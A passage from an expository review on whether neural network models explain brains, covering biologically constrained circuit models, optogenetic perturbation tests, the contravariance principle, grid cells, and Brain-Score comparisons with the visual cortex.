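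The model reproduced the illusion without being trained to, which is a real success. But any network that relied on a quantity like g would reproduce it too, whatever its wiring, so the result is better evidence about what the fly computes than about which cells compute it. The researchers had also used known results to prepare the model, combining the weights of two trained versions so that all eight subtypes of T4 and T5 would prefer the right directions.

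### Constraints that improve predictions in other ways

A constraint can make a model resemble a brain without making its mechanism more accurate. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 100 units on a memory task. Each unit represented one region of the human left hemisphere. In some networks, training favoured connections that reflected the distances between the real regions. Other networks were restricted only in which units received input and produced output, or were not restricted at all.

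The researchers measured how well the five main patterns in each network's activity accounted for brain scans of 100 people doing a different memory task, and compared the result with that of five random patterns. Networks with realistic distances scored on average 5.5 standard deviations above the random patterns, while the other networks did no better than chance. However, the unrestricted networks were the most accurate at the networks' own memory task, at 92% compared with 76%.

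Neighbouring regions tend to have similar activity in brain scans, so any network whose neighbouring units behave alike has an advantage. Beyh and colleagues tested this by retraining 200 networks with the regions in the wrong places but with similar smoothness. These scored 3.4 on average. None matched the networks with the correct layout, so the positions of the regions mattered, but much of the advantage came from smoothness alone. The experiment does not show that people remember things the way the networks do, since the researchers compared only patterns of undisturbed activity.

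Biological constraints can also help a network learn. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Dehghani (2026) reports that networks learned better when they started with weights derived from recorded relationships between cortical neurons, and that giving the units realistic positions added a smaller benefit. But a network that learns well may still solve its task differently from the cortex.

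### Two circuits that only silencing can distinguish

A perturbation test shows more directly whether a constraint brings a model closer to the real mechanism. Researchers fit models to undisturbed activity, with and without the constraint, then disturb the circuit and see which model predicts what happens. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues ran this test on simulated circuits, whose mechanism they knew, and then on mice.

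Two different circuits could produce the same pattern, in which brain areas A and B are both active on half of all trials and both silent on the rest. In a feedforward circuit, outside input activates A on 50% of trials, and A always activates B. In a recurrent circuit, each area independently receives its own outside input on about 29.3% of trials, and either area always activates the other. Both areas are then active unless neither receives input, which gives a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.293)² = 0.5. Recording whether the areas are active could not distinguish the two circuits, however many trials were recorded, but silencing B could.

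| | Both active | Both silent | A active while B is silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward circuit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recurrent circuit | 50% | 50% | 29% |

Sourmpis and colleagues then built two more realistic circuits, each with 250 spiking neurons in area A and 250 in area B. The feedforward circuit had no connections from B back to A, and the recurrent circuit did. They adjusted both so that corresponding neurons had almost the same average activity and the areas responded together on about half of the trials. They recorded 2,000 trials from each circuit and used half of them to fit models. They gave the models no information about whether the circuit was feedforward or recurrent.

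One kind of model was a generic recurrent network of the sort that researchers commonly fit to brain recordings. Its units had smooth outputs instead of spikes, and any unit could excite or inhibit any other. The other kind had four biological constraints:

- Each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a rule known as Dale's law.
- Inhibitory neurons connect only to neurons in their own area.
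- Neurons fire spikes.
- Connections between areas are sparse.

The researchers tested the models by simulating optogenetic stimulation, which uses light to activate a chosen type of cell, in area B. Stimulating the excitatory cells activates the area, and stimulating the inhibitory cells silences it. The table shows the distance between each model's activity in area A and the original circuit's, so lower numbers are better. The table also includes models that lack one of the four constraints. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

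| Model | Feedforward, undisturbed | Feedforward, with light | Recurrent, undisturbed | Recurrent, with light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 ± 0.13 |
| Generic network | 0.16 | 1.15 ± 1.07 | 0.17 | 1.22 ± 0.64 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 ± 0.23 | 0.18 | 2.21 ± 1.60 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 ± 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.19 ± 0.91 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.46 ± 0.19 |
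| Without sparsity | 0.20 | 1.37 ± 1.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.13 |

The generic network fitted the undisturbed trials slightly better than the constrained one but did far worse under stimulation. A researcher who chose between them by fit to ordinary recordings would have picked the wrong one. When the researchers silenced B, area A in the generic network responded on every trial. In the original circuits, silencing B changed the proportion of trials with a response by 3 percentage points in the recurrent circuit and not at all in the feedforward one. Averaged over both circuits and both kinds of stimulation, the generic network mispredicted the change in this proportion by 48.5 points and the constrained network by 7.

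An average error of 7 points is still larger than the 3-point difference that silencing produced between the two circuits. The constrained models avoided the generic network's large mistakes, but one could not reliably tell from their response rates alone which circuit was feedforward. Sourmpis and colleagues also looked for a more specific sign, a quick rise in A's activity when B is activated, which should occur in a circuit with connections from B to A. The constrained models showed this difference between the circuits, but the researchers describe the result as subtle and less likely to be reproducible.

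### Which constraints helped

Dale's law and local inhibition made the most consistent difference. Ordinary recordings often don't determine the sign of a connection. Suppose two cells in B always fire together, each with activity x, and both connect to a cell in A. If the connections have weights of 1 and 1, the cell in A receives x + x = 2x. If they have weights of 3 and −1, it receives 3x − x = 2x, so both models fit equally well. But if light activates only the second cell, the input to A rises in the first model and falls in the other. Dale's law excludes the negative weight if biologists know that the second cell is excitatory.

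Constraining inhibition to be local matters because experimenters silence a cortical area by using light to excite its inhibitory cells, which then suppress their neighbours. In a model without this constraint, the inhibitory cells in area B may also connect directly to area A, so stimulating them suppresses both areas. The resulting change in A looks like the effect of losing input from B, but it comes from connections that the real circuit does not have.

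The evidence that spikes and sparsity help is mixed. Without spikes, the model did better on the feedforward circuit (0.19 compared with 0.25) and worse on the recurrent one (0.46 compared with 0.28), and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest that spikes might matter more for perturbations with precise timing, whereas theirs affected whole populations of cells for 40 milliseconds. Without the preference for sparse connections, the model seemed to do much worse on the feedforward circuit, but the uncertainty was larger than the effect. It did slightly better on the recurrent circuit. This pattern would make sense, since a preference for few connections between areas suits a circuit that has none in one direction, but it may be due to chance.

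### The test in real mice

The researchers then used recordings from 18 mice that had learned to detect a whisker movement. After a one-second delay, a sound signalled that the mouse could lick a spout for water. The models contained 1,500 neurons from six cortical areas involved in the task, and a readout converted their activity into jaw movements. In separate sessions, experimenters had silenced one area at a time, either early in the trial, during the delay or while the mouse was responding.

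The generic network again fitted the undisturbed recordings better, with a distance of 0.62 compared with 0.76 for the constrained network. But it was worse at predicting how silencing would change the proportion of trials with licking, with an average error of 21 percentage points compared with 16. Dale's law and local inhibition again accounted for most of the constrained network's advantage in prediction. The constrained network predicted the effects accurately for three areas, including the anterior lateral motor cortex, but tended to underestimate them for the other three.

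This difference of 5 points is statistically significant, but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers trained only three to six networks of each kind. They also chose the strength of the simulated light so that their own constrained model would reproduce the mice's licking as closely as possible. They did not train the connections on the silencing data, but choosing the light strength this way still used some of the results the models were meant to predict. It may have favoured the constrained network, because a different strength might have suited the generic one better.

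The test also covered only behaviour, because the silencing sessions the researchers used had no recordings of neural activity. A network can correctly predict that a mouse will stop licking but be wrong about how silencing one area affects the others. In the simulated circuits, the researchers could compare the disturbed activity directly, and the advantage of the constraints was much clearer.

The simulated circuits also favoured the constraints, because the researchers had built them from spiking neurons that obeyed Dale's law and had only local inhibition. In a real cortex, a few inhibitory neurons connect to other areas. If one of these long connections contributed to the behaviour, a model with only local inhibition could not include it, however much data the researchers collected. *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* describes a newer model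 that applies the same two rules to a network involved in watching others' actions, so that model has the same limitation.

Sourmpis and colleagues consider biological constraints useful when they concern how the perturbation acts on the circuit and do not make the model too hard to fit. They do not conclude that more biological detail always helps. Light activates cells of a chosen type, and Dale's law and local inhibition specify what cells of each type do to their targets. The same constraints might be of little use for predicting the effects of a drug that blocks one kind of ion channel, because the model would need to include the channel and its effect on each cell's firing, which neither rule describes.

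## Does solving the same task lead a model and a brain to the same mechanism?

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their fly model to detect motion, without fitting it to recordings of neural activity. Researchers who have no wiring diagram often rely on the task alone. They train a network to do something an animal does, then look for similarities between the network's activity and the brain's. Cao and Yamins, who proposed the mapping requirement 3M++, wrote a companion paper on why such similarities should arise and what they would explain.

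### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins think a task can explain why a brain is the way it is. For example, many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges at particular angles. Olshausen and Field trained a small network to transmit images accurately while keeping its total activity low, and its units came to respond to edges in a similar way without being designed to. V1 may therefore have such cells because it also needs to transmit images accurately with little activity.

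Like Chirimuuta's account of normalization, this explains why a brain has a feature, but not how the feature works. But Cao and Yamins also argue that if very few mechanisms can perform a task, any two systems that perform it probably use similar ones. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories. The harder the task, the smaller and less varied the set of solutions, which Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. They therefore advise neuroscientists to study difficult, realistic tasks, because a simplified task may have many solutions that are unlike the brain's.

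To infer a brain's mechanism from a trained network's, one needs three premises:

- The network's task is close to the one that shaped the brain.
- The task is hard enough to rule out most other mechanisms.
- Training searches a similar range of designs to the one that evolution and learning search in animals.

Cao and Yamins accept that these premises can fail. Many species may share a mechanism only because they inherited it from a common ancestor, or because evolution never happened to reach the alternatives. In such cases, we shouldn't expect a network trained on the task to resemble the brain.

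They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A therefore has no more solutions than B, which is why they call the principle a tautology. But A's solutions need not be more alike. If B accepts any number from −10 to 10 and A accepts only −10 and 10, then A is harder and has only two solutions, but they are as far apart as B allows. Finding out whether hard tasks make solutions similar takes a proof or measurements.

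### A proof for minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under certain conditions, two networks must match unit by unit. Their main theorems apply to layered networks in which each unit sums its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero.

They first assume that a linear map relates the two networks' summed inputs in two successive layers. From this, they prove that each unit the task uses in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network with the same summed input, up to a scaling factor. Such a unit has no output until its summed input rises above zero, which puts a kink in its effect on the next layer. A linear map can't remove the kink, so the other network must have a unit that switches on at the same point.

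In the theorem, the difficulty of a task is m, the smallest number of units that a network of a given design can use in a layer and still perform the task well enough. If the layer has d units, a fraction of at least m/d of them have counterparts. For example, if the task requires 60 units and the layer has 100, at least 60% of them have counterparts.

A second theorem assumes a linear relationship only in the final layer and shows that the units in earlier layers must match too. It requires both networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units. It has exceptions, but a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being one.

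Yamins and Nayebi conclude that brains and artificial networks probably have to converge if both are minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task. They leave open whether brains are minimal, and whether training tends to lead to the exceptional networks. Performing the same task also doesn't guarantee the linear relationship that the second theorem starts from. Two networks can label every photograph correctly but give different scores to the wrong labels, and there may be no linear map between the two sets of scores.

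### What grid cells do

Grid cells are a good test of the principle because their activity is so unusual that a network would be unlikely to reproduce it by accident. They are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, and each fires when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice. The cells form groups called modules, and every cell in a module has the same lattice, shifted to a different position.

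Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the evidence that grid cells support path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. In one experiment, researchers removed a type of receptor from the part of the mouse brain that contains grid cells. This disrupted the grid cells but left other cells that respond to position intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. Path integration therefore seems a fairly safe choice of task for comparing a model with grid cells.

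A corridor with 12 places shows why shifted copies are useful. Suppose one module has three cells. Cell 1 fires at places 1, 4, 7 and 10, cell 2 at places 2, 5, 8 and 11, and cell 3 at places 3, 6, 9 and 12. A step forward always moves the activity from cell 1 to cell 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 1, so the same rule works everywhere. This module can't distinguish place 1 from place 4, but a second module of four cells, which repeats every four places, can. Each of the 12 places has its own pair of active cells, so seven cells are enough. Place cells, which are common in the hippocampus, fire at only one place each in the simplest case, so the corridor would require 12 of them.

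### Networks trained to track position

Several research groups have trained recurrent networks to path-integrate, which typically means reporting the positions that result from a sequence of movements. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) found units that fired in grids and others that fired in bands, although many of the grids were square. Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues later obtained hexagonal grids. If the task alone produced the hexagonal grids, that would strongly support the contravariance principle.

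But Sorscher and colleagues' network had to report the activity of artificial place cells instead of coordinates. Each of these cells responded according to a narrow bell curve minus a broad one, as in the difference-of-Gaussians model of the retina. We can think of this response as a sum of waves across the floor. If the bell curves have widths σ₁ and σ₂ and equal volumes, the strength of the wave with wavelength 2π/k is proportional to

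exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

The target is the difference between two bell curves, and it contains almost no very long or very short waves. If the curves have widths of 10 and 20 centimetres, the strongest waves have a wavelength of about 65 centimetres. A single bell curve has no such peak, because longer waves are always stronger. The network does best by representing waves near the peak, and three of these at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice. The target that the researchers chose therefore favours a grid and sets its spacing.

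Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete published a rebuttal in 2022. Sorscher and colleagues replied, and Schaeffer and colleagues responded twice more. According to Dorrell and Whittington, one point of dispute was how finely researchers had to tune the networks to get grid cells. They don't think fine tuning rules out the network as a possible model of the brain, since the brain could use the same settings. That is a fair defence, but if grid cells appear only with settings that the task does not require, the task alone does not explain them.

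Dorrell and Whittington examine the choice of place cells more closely. A single bell curve fits real place cells better, and many of the more realistic choices produce no grid cells in this framework.

Path integration does explain why the lattices in an animal's module share the same orientation. When researchers optimise a code for position without requiring path integration, they can still get hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration gives all the lattices the same orientation.

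Dorrell and Whittington also worked out which codes are best when neurons are scarce and their activity can't be negative. The best code depends on the task and on whether the training objective suits a linear or a nonlinear decoder.

| What the code must do | Suits a linear decoder | Suits a nonlinear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encode position | Place cells with one field | Place cells with several irregular fields |
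| Encode position and path-integrate | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

Real animals have several grid-cell modules. If there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, simple place cells are best in all four cases, even when the code must path-integrate. Path integration therefore leads to grid cells only when combined with other constraints, including a limited number of neurons.

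Dorrell and Whittington argue that, despite the controversy, most of the literature now agrees that grid cells are an accurate, biologically plausible code for position that supports path integration. They have a stake in this conclusion, since Dorrell helped develop one of the theories that predict several modules. But Schaeffer and colleagues have also trained networks that develop several modules, using a different architecture and several additional training objectives. The critics therefore agree that optimisation can produce grid cells. It is still unclear which constraints are necessary, and no model that starts from a task reproduces all the main features of the real system.

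### Grid cells that a network doesn't need

Even a network that develops grid cells may not use them to path-integrate. In rodents, some cells fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction. In the leading model of the circuit, these cells send activity to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction, so the position represented by the active cells moves with the animal. Connections estimated from the timing of the cells' spikes match this model.

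Trained networks with a standard recurrent architecture seem to work differently. Two groups of researchers found that the units that fire in bands do the path integration, and that the network can do it without the grid cells. In Chu and colleagues' explanation, the network splits movement across the floor into several one-dimensional problems. Units arranged in a ring track movement along each direction, which makes them fire in bands. The grid cells form from the bands because the training objective favours grids.

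Disrupting grid cells therefore impairs path integration in mice but not in these networks. Both the mice and the networks perform the task and have grid cells, but the cells play a different causal role in each. Comparing firing patterns alone would not have revealed this difference. Dorrell and Whittington regard the discrepancy as an open question, and a different architecture or training objective might remove it.

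### Measuring how much trained networks differ

Beyond grid cells, researchers have compared large numbers of networks trained on the same task. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that such networks could share an arrangement of fixed points (states in which the activity stays until an input moves it) while the geometry of their activity varied widely. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found many solutions to each task, which fell into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for a single task.

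In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the contravariance principle directly. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 networks for each combination of task and setting. One was a flip-flop task, in which a network receives occasional positive or negative pulses on several channels and must remember the sign of the latest pulse on each. The others were comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves, and path integration. They trained all the networks to a similar level of error.

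To compare dynamics, the researchers expanded each network's activity into more dimensions, then approximated how it changes from one step to the next with a matrix A. The distance between two networks is the smallest difference between A₁ and CA₂C⁻¹ over all rotations and reflections C. Two networks can therefore count as identical even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. When comparing connection weights, the researchers allowed only a renumbering of the units. To compare behaviour, they measured how much errors varied between networks when the trials, or the delays within them, were twice as long as in training.

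| Change | Dynamics | Connections | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More different | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | More different | More different |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or simple connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

"Feature learning" is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity, instead of relying on whatever its random starting weights provide.

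The researchers usually made a task harder by adding channels. This fits Cao and Yamins' definition of a harder task, because a network that handles three flip-flop channels can also handle two. Lengthening the delay between two pulses, or requiring the network to report the size of their difference as well as its sign, had the same effects. In these experiments, the principle therefore holds for dynamics but not for connections.

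Huang and colleagues think the connections diverge because harder tasks move the weights further from their random starting values. But their measure may exaggerate the divergence. The distance between two sets of weights grows if all the weights get larger, even if their pattern stays the same. The measure also counts flipped signs on certain weights as a difference, although the networks' nonlinear function allows those signs to flip without changing the output. These problems make it harder to say how much more varied the mechanisms become, but they don't affect the finding about dynamics.

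Larger networks were more alike than smaller ones, at least when the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant. This happened even though a larger network has at least as many solutions, since it can do anything a smaller one can by leaving some units unused. Similarity must therefore depend on which solutions training tends to find, and not only on how many exist.

### Solutions that training rarely finds

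Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, looked for solutions that ordinary training misses. In one of their tasks, a network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue, and must keep a running total of the cued stream. They trained 40 networks from different random starting weights, and all learned the same solution. Each network had two lines of nearly fixed points, one for each cue, and the position of the network's state along the line represented the total.

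Qian and Pehlevan showed that the task has more than one workable solution by training another network with a penalty for resembling the first. The better a linear map could predict the first network's activity from the new one's, the larger the penalty. This comparison left out the activity that directly produces the output. The new network still learned the task, but its activity oscillated, and it did not use lines of fixed points to store the total.

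They also found alternatives for two other tasks. Ordinary networks remembered an angle as a fixed position on a ring, but an alternative network held it in activity that kept rotating. The alternatives usually did somewhat worse under training conditions, but one did much better than the ordinary networks on the hardest angle trials, which had a lot of noise and required holding the angle in memory for a long time.

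A defender of the contravariance principle could reply that we should expect simple tasks like these to have several solutions. Qian and Pehlevan suggest that alternatives might be harder to find for networks that must perform many tasks, and a stricter standard of accuracy might rule out some of the alternatives they found. But the experiment shows that agreement among trained networks is weak evidence that a task has only one solution, because training the networks in the same way could by itself make them agree.

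Evolution and animal learning may favour different solutions than training does. Qian and Pehlevan cite recordings from monkeys that show signs of rotating activity during memory, which resembles their alternatives, but recordings from animals choosing between two streams look more like the ordinary networks. They also cite a study by Pagan and colleagues, in which many networks trained on a similar task covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with the neural data.

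### Which parts of the mechanism the task determines

Some features of a mechanism follow from the task. A network that solves the flip-flop task with three channels must be able to give 2³ = 8 different outputs after the pulses have ended. At that point, the output can depend only on the network's internal state, so the network needs at least eight distinguishable states, as does a brain that performs the task. But the task alone does not determine whether these states are fixed points or oscillations.

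Similarly, any system that path-integrates must store information from which its position can be recovered, and update it as the system moves. Rodents and trained networks both do this, but apparently with different cells. A shared task is therefore good evidence about what information a system must keep and how that information must change. It can also be evidence about the dynamics, if the task is hard and the model's learning favours the same solutions as the animal's brain. Huang and colleagues' results support this only for artificial networks that share an architecture and a training method.

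A shared task is much weaker evidence about individual cells and connections. Harder tasks made the weights of Huang and colleagues' networks differ more, and crabs can produce similar rhythms with quite different conductances. Even the fly models, which had the same wiring and task, predicted different preferred directions for T4c. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems could justify stronger conclusions about individual units, but only if researchers can show that the brain area is close to minimal and that its output closely matches the model's.

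## Do deep networks that predict the visual cortex explain it?

Researchers have compared networks with brains most often in vision. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last area of the ventral visual stream, do. Many researchers have since called such networks the best available models of primate vision. Critics reply that a network can predict neurons' responses very well and still recognise objects differently from the brain.

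### How Brain-Score works

*Brain-Score*, a public platform from the MIT Quest for Intelligence, ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes one of its main tests.

Experimenters showed monkeys 2,560 images for a tenth of a second each. Each image had a single object on an unrelated natural background. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 88 in V4, an earlier area of the stream, and averaged each site's activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

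An analyst then gives the same images to a network and reads the activity of each unit in one layer. The analyst uses 90% of the images to fit a linear map from these units to each recording site, like the maps that Cao and Yamins use. The analyst then uses the map to predict the responses to the remaining 10% and correlates the predictions with the recordings. The analyst does this ten times, with a different 10% each time, and takes the median correlation across the sites in an area. Neurons respond a little differently to each presentation of the same image, so no model can reach a correlation of 1. Brain-Score divides the median by the highest correlation that this noise allows. If the highest possible correlation is 0.8 and the network's median is 0.4, the score is 0.5.

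To score behaviour, the analyst uses a classifier to label 240 images from the network's activity, then compares the classifier's mistakes with those of primates. The overall score is the average of the neural and behavioural scores.

This average can hide a poor match to neurons. Suppose network A scores 0.50 on neurons and 0.40 on behaviour, and network B scores 0.42 and 0.60. B has the higher average, 0.51 to 0.45, although A predicts neurons better. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, found that the two networks at the top of Brain-Score ranked only 71st and 75th on neurons. Across 80 networks and 69 measures of similarity to primates, the average correlation between two measures was 0.198. A network's scores can differ widely even on measures of the same brain area. One network scored 0.783 on one set of V1 recordings, in the top ten,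 and 0.245 on another, outside the top 110.

A high neural score shows that the network contains much of the information that distinguishes the neuron's responses to different images, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, because the same weights have to work for every image. But nobody separated the features that usually occur together in a photograph, so the score does not show which of them the neuron responds to.

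### Larger networks reach a plateau

For several years, networks that labelled photographs more accurately also predicted neurons' responses better. The 2018 paper that introduced the Brain-Score platform reported that this relationship weakened once networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks to find out what more computing power would achieve. If C is the number of training operations divided by 10¹³, their fitted curves are

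neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

According to these curves, going from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations raises the neural score from 0.35 to 0.42 and the behavioural score from 0.19 to 0.39. Another hundredfold increase adds 0.15 to the behavioural score but only 0.03 to the neural score, which can never pass 0.48. So as networks get larger, their mistakes become more like a primate's, but their activity hardly becomes more like that of the neurons.

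Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found a plateau in all eight sets of recordings, which included electrode recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people. Its height varied a lot. With linear maps, the average score was 0.80 on a large set of monkey recordings, 0.69 on a large set of human brain scans and 0.25 on a noisy set of recordings from the human scalp. Training a network partly on brain recordings helped only slightly, raising one network's average score from 0.529 to 0.535 while its accuracy at labelling photographs fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

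Using more images to fit the map from network to brain raised the scores most, although it does not change the network. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves approach a perfect score as the number of images grows. A score therefore depends partly on how much data went into the map, and two networks should be compared only if they had the same recordings and the same kind of map. The maps are also very flexible, with an average of 230 million weights. Gokce and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction does not by itself show that a network and a brain have corresponding mechanisms.

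In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) tested hundreds of networks, 30% of which labelled photographs as accurately as people. They found that the best match to IT declined, rather than levelling off, as accuracy rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019. Gokce and colleagues found instead that the most accurate networks still had the highest average scores, by a shrinking margin. The results may disagree because the two groups used different recordings, and because Linsley and colleagues drew their trend through the best networks at each level of accuracy. Both results imply that making networks better at labelling photographs no longer makes them much better at predicting neurons.

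### Different networks, similar scores

The networks that reach the plateau have very different designs. In a convolutional network, each unit in an early layer receives input from a small patch of the image. In a vision transformer, every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer. After little training, convolutional networks and CORnet-S, a network with feedback modelled on the ventral stream, match the brain better than vision transformers do, but with enough training the differences mostly disappear. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports a similar result for human IT, though trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variation there than untrained ones.

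Gokce and colleagues suggest that training on natural images pushes all these networks towards a common way of representing those images. The contravariance principle predicts this. But the networks would also get similar scores if they differed in ways the test cannot detect.

More demanding comparisons do find such differences. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) used scans of people watching short videos. Diverse networks seemed equally good on a standard test. The researchers then checked whether a network that matched one brain area also had that area's pattern of similarity to the other areas. These patterns varied very little between people, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them.

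Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, mapped in both directions, as Thobani and colleagues do. One monkey's neurons predicted another's about as well as the reverse, but networks predicted monkeys much better than monkeys predicted networks. The networks therefore seem to contain many surplus features that IT lacks. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two directions in a way that penalises this imbalance:

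combined score = 2FR / (F + R)

F is the percentage of variation in the brain explained by the network, and R is the percentage of variation in the network explained by the brain. The combined score is 50 if both are 50, but 32 if F is 80 and R is 20.

### Predicting a neuron from the wrong feature

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, the best-known attack on these comparisons, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that a network can predict neurons' responses using features that merely correlate with the ones people and monkeys use. They repeat Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin's example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but has no gears. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with replies from many researchers.

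Suppose an IT neuron responds to shape, with an activity of 1 for anything shaped like a cat and −1 for anything shaped like an elephant. A network has a unit that responds only to surface texture, with an activity of 1 for fur and −1 for wrinkled grey skin. Because each animal's shape and texture go together in natural photographs, the unit predicts the neuron's activity perfectly, even for new photographs. Only an unnatural image can expose the error. For a cat with an elephant's skin, the neuron's activity is 1 but the unit predicts −1.

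Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marin Dujmović and colleagues added small patches to photographs, in positions that gave away the object's category. A network trained on these images learned to rely on the patches. The researchers compared it with monkey IT by checking whether pairs of images that produced very different activity in one also did so in the other. With the patches in certain positions, the network matched IT as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. This shows that a good match is possible without any similarity in how the two systems recognise objects. It does not show that ordinary networks get their scores this way, because the researchers chose those positions to reflect the monkeys' data.

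A more realistic worry is that the networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Given a cat with an elephant's skin, one network answered "elephant" with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. Across many such images, people answered according to shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so about 22% of the time. CORnet-S also relies mostly on texture, although its creators described it as the best current model of the ventral stream.

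Newer networks do much better on this test. Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's figure to about 81% by training it on images with misleading textures. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters.

However, a network can rely on shape without using it as people do. Nicholas Baker and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes. Making the outline jagged, which spoils small details but keeps the overall shape, reduced the networks' accuracy more than rearranging the object's parts did. The opposite was true for people. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues took a network that had learned to classify mainly by shape, froze 49 of its 50 layers, and trained it on new objects that it could identify either by shape or by a simpler feature, such as the colour of one segment. The network used the simpler feature, whereas people relied on shape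 and could not learn some of the simpler features.

Bowers and colleagues also object that Brain-Score discards information that could reveal such differences. Some of its behavioural data come from experiments that varied the images, for example by replacing photographs with line drawings, but the platform averages over all the conditions. Results for a single condition can be very different from the average. For images reduced to their edges, the agreement between people and the ten top-ranked networks on which images they got wrong was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bowers and colleagues want modellers to spend less effort on improving averages and more on explaining experiments that change one feature at a time.

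### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering better ones. They also think that testing a separate model for each phenomenon would fragment the field, whereas a public set of benchmarks lets everyone compare the same models on the same data. They propose adding any missing experiments to Brain-Score.

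Common benchmarks make it harder for modellers to choose only the tests that suit them, but adding an experiment helps only if the score captures what made the experiment informative. MIT Quest for Intelligence lists a 2026 conference paper by Dujmović and colleagues on a Brain-Score benchmark for Gestalt processing, the way people group parts of a scene into wholes. According to its title, networks can do well on the benchmark without processing images in this human-like way.

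Golan, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses. A large enough network can approximate any dynamical system, so experiments can refute particular networks but not networks in general. Golan and colleagues regard the long list of failures as a sign of progress. The discovery that networks relied on texture, for example, led researchers to develop training methods that make them rely more on shape. Golan and colleagues also reject the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments. A controlled experiment answers a specific question but may miss what makes real scenes difficult. Large sets of natural images include that difficulty but may not distinguish between mechanisms, so a good model should account for the results of both.

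This seems a good defence of using networks, but it also strengthens Colaço and colleagues' case for specifying which features of a particular network the brain is supposed to share.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that some researchers have exaggerated how well networks model vision, and that networks still differ from people in important ways. But they think these differences describe current networks and may not last. Networks used to perform badly on distorted images, and some now match or outperform people on many distortions. Wichmann and colleagues are not surprised that networks trained to label still photographs fail on other visual tasks, since nobody expects a model of motion perception to predict how bright a surface looks. They want models that explain vision as well as predict it, because prediction alone doesn't help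 us understand vision, though they wouldn't trust an explanation that predicts nothing.

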